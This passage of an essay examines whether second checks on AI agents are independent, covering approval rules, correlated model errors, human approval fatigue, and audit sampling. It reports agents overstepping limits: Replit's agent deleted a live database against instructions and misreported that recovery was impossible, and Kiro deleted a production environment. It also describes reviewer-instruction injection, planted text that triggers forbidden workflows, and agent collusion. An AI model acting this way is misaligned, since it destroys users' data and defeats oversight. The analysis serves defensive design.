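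The rule applies only where the owners require approvals. Elsewhere, the developer can review and merge Copilot's work alone, since GitHub requires only that a human do it. The risks page also doesn't cover a colleague who asks Copilot for further changes to the pull request and then approves them. GitHub has the information to catch this, because each of Copilot's commits (saved changes) lists the person who requested it as a co-author.

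The rule doesn't cover every approval either. By default, the automated scripts that test new code don't run on Copilot's changes until a person clicks a button, because the scripts may have access to passwords. Anyone who can change the code may click it, including the developer who started the agent. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to remove this step. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) presents removing it as a way to get test results faster, "despite the risks".

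Copilot can also review code. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators can now let its approval count as a required one, so it may replace a person's. The setting is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. New commits cancel Copilot's approval, as they would a person's.

A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended full Copilot reviews to pull requests that Copilot's own agent opens. Neither announcement specifies whether Copilot's approval counts on those pull requests. If it does, a developer could assign a task to Copilot, have Copilot approve the result and merge it herself with no other person involved, even though her own approval doesn't count. The SLSA standard avoids this by requiring both trusted parties to be human.

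The author of a change can also influence the reviewer. GitHub says Copilot reads its review instructions from the branch with the proposed changes, so that developers can test new instructions before merging them. An author, human or AI, could therefore add a line telling the reviewer to ignore a certain kind of fault, much as the bookkeeper did with her approval agent. Administrators who let Copilot approve code should at least exclude the instruction files from those it may approve.

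### Authors and publishers in ContextNest

Anyone who can edit the policies an agent follows can change what the agent does. If a firm's payment agent looks up the rule that two directors must approve any payment above $25,000, an employee who raises that threshold to $50,000 can get a $48,000 invoice paid without the directors' approval.

Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026), in *ContextNest*, describe a system for storing such documents. Agents can use only published versions. For any version v with author α(v), the party p who publishes it must satisfy

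p ≠ α(v).

This applies even to a reviewer with full powers. ContextNest enforces it in the service that changes a document's status rather than in the web page, so altering the page can't bypass it.

The rule is off by default. A new collection of documents starts in "ungoverned" mode, where ContextNest approves each document as soon as its author creates it. That suits one person's notes. An organization can turn the rule on later by changing one setting, but the earlier approvals stay in the history, so someone other than the author should recheck those documents.

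ContextNest typically identifies people by email address, so someone with two addresses can write a version under one and publish it under the other. An agent with its own address could also write a version for its owner to publish. Sulpovar and colleagues leave agent identity to future work.

The formula also checks only the author of the latest version. Suppose the bookkeeper changes the limit to $50,000 in a draft, and a colleague then corrects a comma and saves a new version. The colleague is now the author, so the rule lets the bookkeeper publish her own figure. Comparing the publisher with everyone who has edited the document since its last published version would prevent this.

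### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST has been asking how to identify agents since February 2026 but hasn't yet published finished guidance. It began with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could work for agents inside a company. The paper left agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

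Booth and colleagues also ask companies and other readers how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action, how to handle delegation when it acts for somebody else, and how to tie its identity to a human's when a person has to approve something. Another of their questions is how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the program for a talk by Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, which still described the demonstration project as planned in November. The NIST center responsible, NCCoE, has a summary of the comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and still invites more.

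The August blog post is more definite. It says agents need their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the person or system that operates them, and recommends short-lived credentials and narrow permissions. It also warns that frequent approval requests make people careless. But neither the concept paper nor the post mentions separation of duties. A company could follow all this advice and still let one employee own both the agent that proposes a payment and the agent that approves it.

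### Replit and Kiro

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, which sells programming tools. He had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies, Fortune and other outlets reported.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The agent had told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the data, but restoring an earlier version worked, and Masad pointed out that Replit kept backups.

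Lemkin's order was only text for the model to follow. The agent had permission to change the live database, and nothing outside the model required anyone to approve the change first. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, which removes the agent's access to live data during ordinary development. This is a better safeguard than a stricter instruction, but changes to the live database still need a second party's approval.

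In February 2026 the Financial Times reported a similar event at AWS, citing people familiar with it. In December 2025, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a live system. Kiro decided to delete and rebuild the system's environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. According to the newspaper, Amazon treated the agent as an extension of the engineer using it and gave it the same permissions. The newspaper also reported that the engineers didn't need a second person's approval for the changes, although they normally would have.

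Amazon published a rebuttal the same day. It blamed user error, saying that an engineer's role had broader access than intended and that any other tool or a manual action could have caused the same problem. It described the effect as very limited, with an interruption in one region to one service that customers use to examine their costs. Amazon also said the newspaper's report of a second outage involving an AI tool was false as far as AWS was concerned.

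The dispute is mostly about whether to blame the agent or the permissions, but the two explanations are compatible. Kiro could delete the environment because it acted with an engineer's access and, in the newspaper's account, nobody else had to approve the deletion. Amazon said it had since introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems, a control that would also apply to an engineer working without an agent.

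## Whether the second check is independent

Amazon responded to the Kiro outage by requiring peer review. The firm can have two parties with different owners handle the $48,000 invoice. Neither measure helps much if the second party tends to miss the same errors as the first.

Suppose each of two checkers misses a bad invoice with probability p. Let r be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they miss errors independently and 1 if they always miss the same ones. The chance that both miss is what independence would give, p × p, plus the covariance of the two misses, which is r·p(1 − p):

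P(both miss) = p² + r·p(1 − p).

Dividing by p gives the chance that the second checker misses an error that has already got past the first. With p = 5 percent, the results are:

| Correlation r | Both miss | Second misses what the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

When the correlation between the two checkers' errors (r) is 0.5, both miss the same error ten times as often as when r = 0. Training also prevents a smaller share of these double misses when errors are correlated. If both checkers halve their error rate, double misses fall to a quarter of their previous level at r = 0 but only to about half at r = 0.5.

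The formula assumes that errors occur at random. Someone who forges an invoice will choose a kind of forgery that both checkers tend to miss, so fraud will get past them more often than the formula predicts.

### Three approvals at Citibank

On August 11, 2020, Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to the lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. It also sent them nearly $900 million of its own money, enough to repay the whole loan.

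The bank's software could process this interest payment only by treating the loan as if Revlon were paying it off. To keep the principal inside the bank, staff had to set three fields on the screen to redirect it to an internal account. The contractor who entered the payment set only one, believing that was enough. The second contractor, who checked his work, and the senior manager at the bank who gave the final approval believed the same.

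The software warned the people handling the payment that money was about to leave the bank, but it didn't state the amount, and they were expecting some money to leave. Citibank noticed the mistake the next day. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million. A court ruled in February 2021 that they could keep it, but an appeals court reversed the decision in September 2022.

For this error r was 1, so three approvals gave no more protection than one. A fourth person with the same training would probably have approved the payment too. Someone who knew nothing about the software but compared the outgoing total with $7.8 million would have stopped it.

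### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals often require two nurses to verify a high-risk drug before one of them gives it. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, researchers watched teams treat simulated emergencies in children. At the double-check, 29 errors in ordering or preparing drugs were still uncorrected, and all 29 reached the patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the incorrect step but missed the error. In the other 15, the check apparently didn't cover that step. An emergency makes everyone more likely to miss things, so we can't distinguish a high p from a high r using these numbers.

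Evidence from ordinary wards is mixed. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* links double-checking to a 30 percent lower risk of omitted doses, but it also cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the comparisons in that review did not define or investigate how closely nurses kept to independent checks.

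Two nurses' signatures for a dose don't show whether the second check was independent, which is a serious gap. The second nurse may have worked out the dose herself, or she may have heard her colleague's answer and agreed with it. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, calls the latter a "primed" check. It lists frequent interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms and the lack of a second nurse among the reasons staff don't follow the double-checking procedure.

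Survey evidence is also inconclusive. *Medical error in neonatal units* reports on 89 Italian units. Compared with units that double-checked all drugs during preparation, those that double-checked only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting five or more errors a year. Units with no double-check had 1.65 times the odds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Checking only some drugs appears worse than checking none, probably because the units differ in other ways, such as how carefully they count their errors.

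### Two officials and one bribe

Dual control, also called the four-eyes principle, is also a standard recommendation against corruption. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested it with 192 participants at the University of Munich. One player could offer an official a bribe of up to 12 tokens, which the experimenter tripled. The official could refuse the bribe, keep it and do nothing, or keep it and do the briber a favor. The favor cost the official 4 tokens and gave the briber 16, while other participants or a charity lost 24. The same players met for ten rounds.

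In some sessions two officials decided jointly. If they still disagreed after a minute of online chat, the honest choice took effect, so either could veto the deal. If each official would have accepted a quarter of the deals, and they had decided independently, about 6 percent of the deals would have succeeded.

| Who decided | Corrupt deals that succeeded |
|---|---|
| One official | 25% |
| Two officials, each receiving the full tripled bribe | 47% |
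| Two officials, sharing the bribe and the cost | 42% |

Adding a second official made corruption more common. In any single round, an official earns most by taking the bribe and doing nothing in return. Schikora concludes from the players' choices and messages that pairs of officials were better at working out that reliably exchanging favors paid more over ten rounds. The chat also let them talk each other out of concern for the people who would lose.

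The experiment is a hard and in some respects unfair test of the principle, because both officials profited from the deal and nobody could catch them. In a firm, the person who approves an invoice normally gets nothing from a colleague's bribe and may report it. But the experiment does show that a veto offers little protection when the person who holds it has the same interests as everyone else involved.

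### Clicking "approve" for an agent

Developers of coding agents can measure a second check much better than hospitals can, because their software records every click. By default, many of these agents ask the user before running a risky command. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93 percent of these requests, and in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that the figure was 97 percent by August 2026.

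A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since most requests are harmless. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code showed them, so they read at least some of what they are shown. To test whether they also read the requests, someone has to insert a harmful one and see whether they reject it.

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The company also gave the same commands to the model that screens requests in auto mode, its alternative to asking the user. Its published totals imply these counts:

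| | Model blocked it | Model allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped 13.6 percent of the commands and the model stopped 89 percent. If the testers' misses had been independent of the model's, both would have missed about 100 commands instead of 110, which makes r about 0.09. By that measure, the testers were a nearly independent second check on the model. But they would have stopped only six of the 116 commands that the model missed, because they approved most commands. A low r is useful only if p is also reasonably low.

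The testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This is approval fatigue, in which people who have to approve many harmless requests stop reading them.

The study is limited because Anthropic ran it to support a change to its own product, and the testers weren't working on code they cared about. A developer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. Still, the catch rate of one in seven would have to rise a lot before manual approval became a strong control.

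Users also switch the control off. The same post reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the permission request showed a command without making its effect clear.

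### When a model screens the requests

OpenAI replaced most human approvals in its coding agent, Codex, with a separate reviewing agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes what happens to 10,000 typical actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stay within a sandbox and need no approval. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses seven. Codex finds a safer method in four of those seven cases and stops to ask the user in the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

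The reviewer refused 90.3 percent of made-up cases in which an agent went too far while trying to be helpful. Anthropic's screening model missed 17 percent of 52 real cases of this kind, which came from the company's own employees' sessions. In the cases it missed, the model usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

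Asking people less often doesn't necessarily make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group was asked about every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven unrequested ones. A third group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

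| Who decided | Requests per person | Share of unrequested actions approved when asked | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 18 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| A model, then the user | 10 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| The user's own rules, then the user | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

The model made no screening errors, but people who saw only ten requests approved slightly more of the bad ones. The rules helped even less, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then usually approved the request when asked. Ten requests may be too few to cause fatigue, so screening could perform better over a full working day with a real agent than it did in this short test.

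### Models that check models

If people approve too readily, a firm may prefer to have a second model check the first. The firm then needs to know how often models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more possible answers, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

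These percentages aren't values of r, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured r directly. Nine models from seven developers had to decide, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labeled. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. For k judges with average correlation r, the number of independent votes they are worth is

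k / (1 + (k − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

However many similar judges a firm adds, it can't get the equivalent of more than about 2.6 independent judges (1/0.391). All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, that would be expected on fewer than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model.

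With r = 0.391 and p = 5 percent, two checkers would both miss about 2.1 percent of errors. This is only a rough guide to payments, because the models in this test were wrong about a third of the time, on sentences that people often disagree about, and r could be quite different for rare, clear errors. The models are also older than today's best. If newer models follow the trend that Kim and colleagues found, their r will be higher, but they also make fewer errors. If p fell from 5 to 2 percent while r rose from 0.4 to 0.6, the two checkers would still both miss fewer errors.

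*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a higher figure. Models from three developers forecast 568 events, and their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Much of that correlation probably comes from how error is measured, because two sensible forecasters who both give an event a 60 percent chance will both be 40 points too low if it happens and 60 points too high if it doesn't.

A different kind of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took the mistakes that a cheaper type of grading model had made most confidently and gave the same items to language models. The language models repeated the wrong answer in 86.5 percent of their verdicts, compared with 47.9 percent expected from their usual pattern of answers. This sample was severe, but confident mistakes are the ones a second check is supposed to catch. On a set of medical questions with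 another model of the cheaper type, the figures were lower, at 44.4 and 24.8 percent.

Models also tend to favor their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model that graded medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8 percent of the bias, so most of it doesn't depend on labels. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found the same tendency in all the models it tested that handle images as well as text, and signs that related models favor each other's work.

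In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five of six judge models favored their own answers, and the sixth, Claude Haiku 4.5, was close to neutral. Two of the six marked down answers from models that generate text the same way they do. A firm therefore can't assume the size or even the direction of the bias for the pair of models it uses.

### Forty-eight versions of one program

Software engineers met the same problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run together, and the majority decides the output. The method is very reliable if the versions fail independently. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do by having 27 programmers at two universities each write a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million test cases, the programs failed together far more often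 than they would have if their failures were independent, although the programmers hadn't communicated. They had found the same parts of the task hard, especially some of the geometry.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, using models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the entry test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

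Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a group of three that took a majority vote failed 131 times. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed less than once.

Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed, so given the overall average, the others must have averaged about 416 failures each, slightly more than the average single program. Voting seems to have worked very well unless two of the three programs shared a fault, in which case it didn't help. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared faults to parts of the specification that were hard or ambiguous. A firm that gives two agents the same vague payment policy should therefore expect them to misread it in the same way.

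### Collusion between agents

Correlated checkers make the same mistake without any contact, whereas colluding checkers cooperate. The formula can miss collusion, because two agents may have a low r on ordinary errors and still act together in the few cases that matter. None of the studies above measured how often agents collude.

A bookkeeper who suggests a fraud to the treasurer may lose her job, but an agent doesn't face that risk. Two copies of one model are also likely to respond to the same suggestion in the same way, so if one goes along with an improper request, the other is a poor safeguard. Neither copy has to start the fraud, since an outsider may plant text that reaches both.

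Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewing agent doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. For serious actions, a cautious firm would count all copies of one model as a single party, as it already should for agents that share an owner or a password. It would also require a person or a fixed program among the approvers, and limit what the acting and checking agents can send each other.

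### Making the checks less alike

Using models from different developers is the easiest remedy, but the gain is modest. After controlling for accuracy and other features, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than two from different companies. Shared architecture accounted for another 8 points where they could measure it. Kohli's panel used models from seven developers and was still worth only about two independent votes. Choosing a different developer is still worthwhile because it prevents a model from grading its own work.

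Giving the checkers different information looks more promising. The storekeeper who looks for the machine and the treasurer who checks the bank details will rarely miss the same thing. With models, removing information can also help. Anthropic found that its screening model caught more overeager actions when it saw only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. An agent can't persuade a reviewer that never reads its explanations. In L3M, where the agent could defend its request, nine in ten second rounds ended with approval.

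People need more information than most requests give them. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, use an agent that may send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. Planted text makes the agent copy the full invoices into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. Nothing in the request looks wrong. In their experiment, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions with one of four displays:

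| What the person saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Better information cut unsafe approvals by more than half, but people still approved a quarter of the unsafe requests. The last improvement, from linking the steps, could be due to chance. Each decision took about twice as long as with a short description, which makes this kind of review impractical hundreds of times a day.

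Fixed rules have different weaknesses from both people and models, because a program doesn't get tired and can't be persuaded. Hossain and colleagues also used their record of where each file came from to block actions automatically. For one agent, this cut the share of unsafe actions that went through from 43.3 to 5.0 percent, with little disruption to legitimate work. In Jing's tests, too, a gate did far better than instructing the model to ask first. A rule that held any Revlon payment far above the interest due would have caught Citibank's mistake. But somebody has to think of the rule beforehand, and many bad actions are hard to describe in a rule.

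Random assignment, which Clark and Wilson suggested, has some support from experiments with people. In 2004 Klaus Abbink tested a bribery game and found less bribery when officials changed partners at random than when they kept the same partners. Schikora's officials, by contrast, had ten rounds to get used to each other. None of the studies above tested random assignment with AI agents. Choosing at random among copies of the same model would change very little, because every copy has the same faults.

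The remaining option is for a third party to examine a random sample afterward. *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws* (Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,506 people in nine countries, which found substantially less bribery when a monitor might detect, report and punish it. Olken also found that audits reduced theft from Indonesian road projects. Both studies involved people who fear punishment. For AI agents, sampling mainly helps the firm find and fix problems.

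A sample is better at finding repeated problems than single ones. If an auditor examines 5 percent of payments and recognizes every bad one in that sample, a single bad payment has a 95 percent chance of being missed. The chance of missing all of 20 bad payments is 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent, and for 100 it is below 1 percent. The auditor also needs records to examine, but in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) only 20 percent of the developers logged or audited what their agents did.

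A firm can measure its own p and r instead of borrowing figures from other tests. It can plant known bad invoices, give each one to both checkers separately, block the payments whatever they decide, and count how many get past both. The test has to be fairly large. With p at 5 percent, 100 planted invoices would produce an average of 0.25 double misses at r = 0 and 2.6 at r = 0.5, which are hard to tell apart. With 1,000, the averages would be 2.5 and 26. A person can't review 1,000 fake invoices without noticing the test or getting tired, but two agents can do it in an afternoon.
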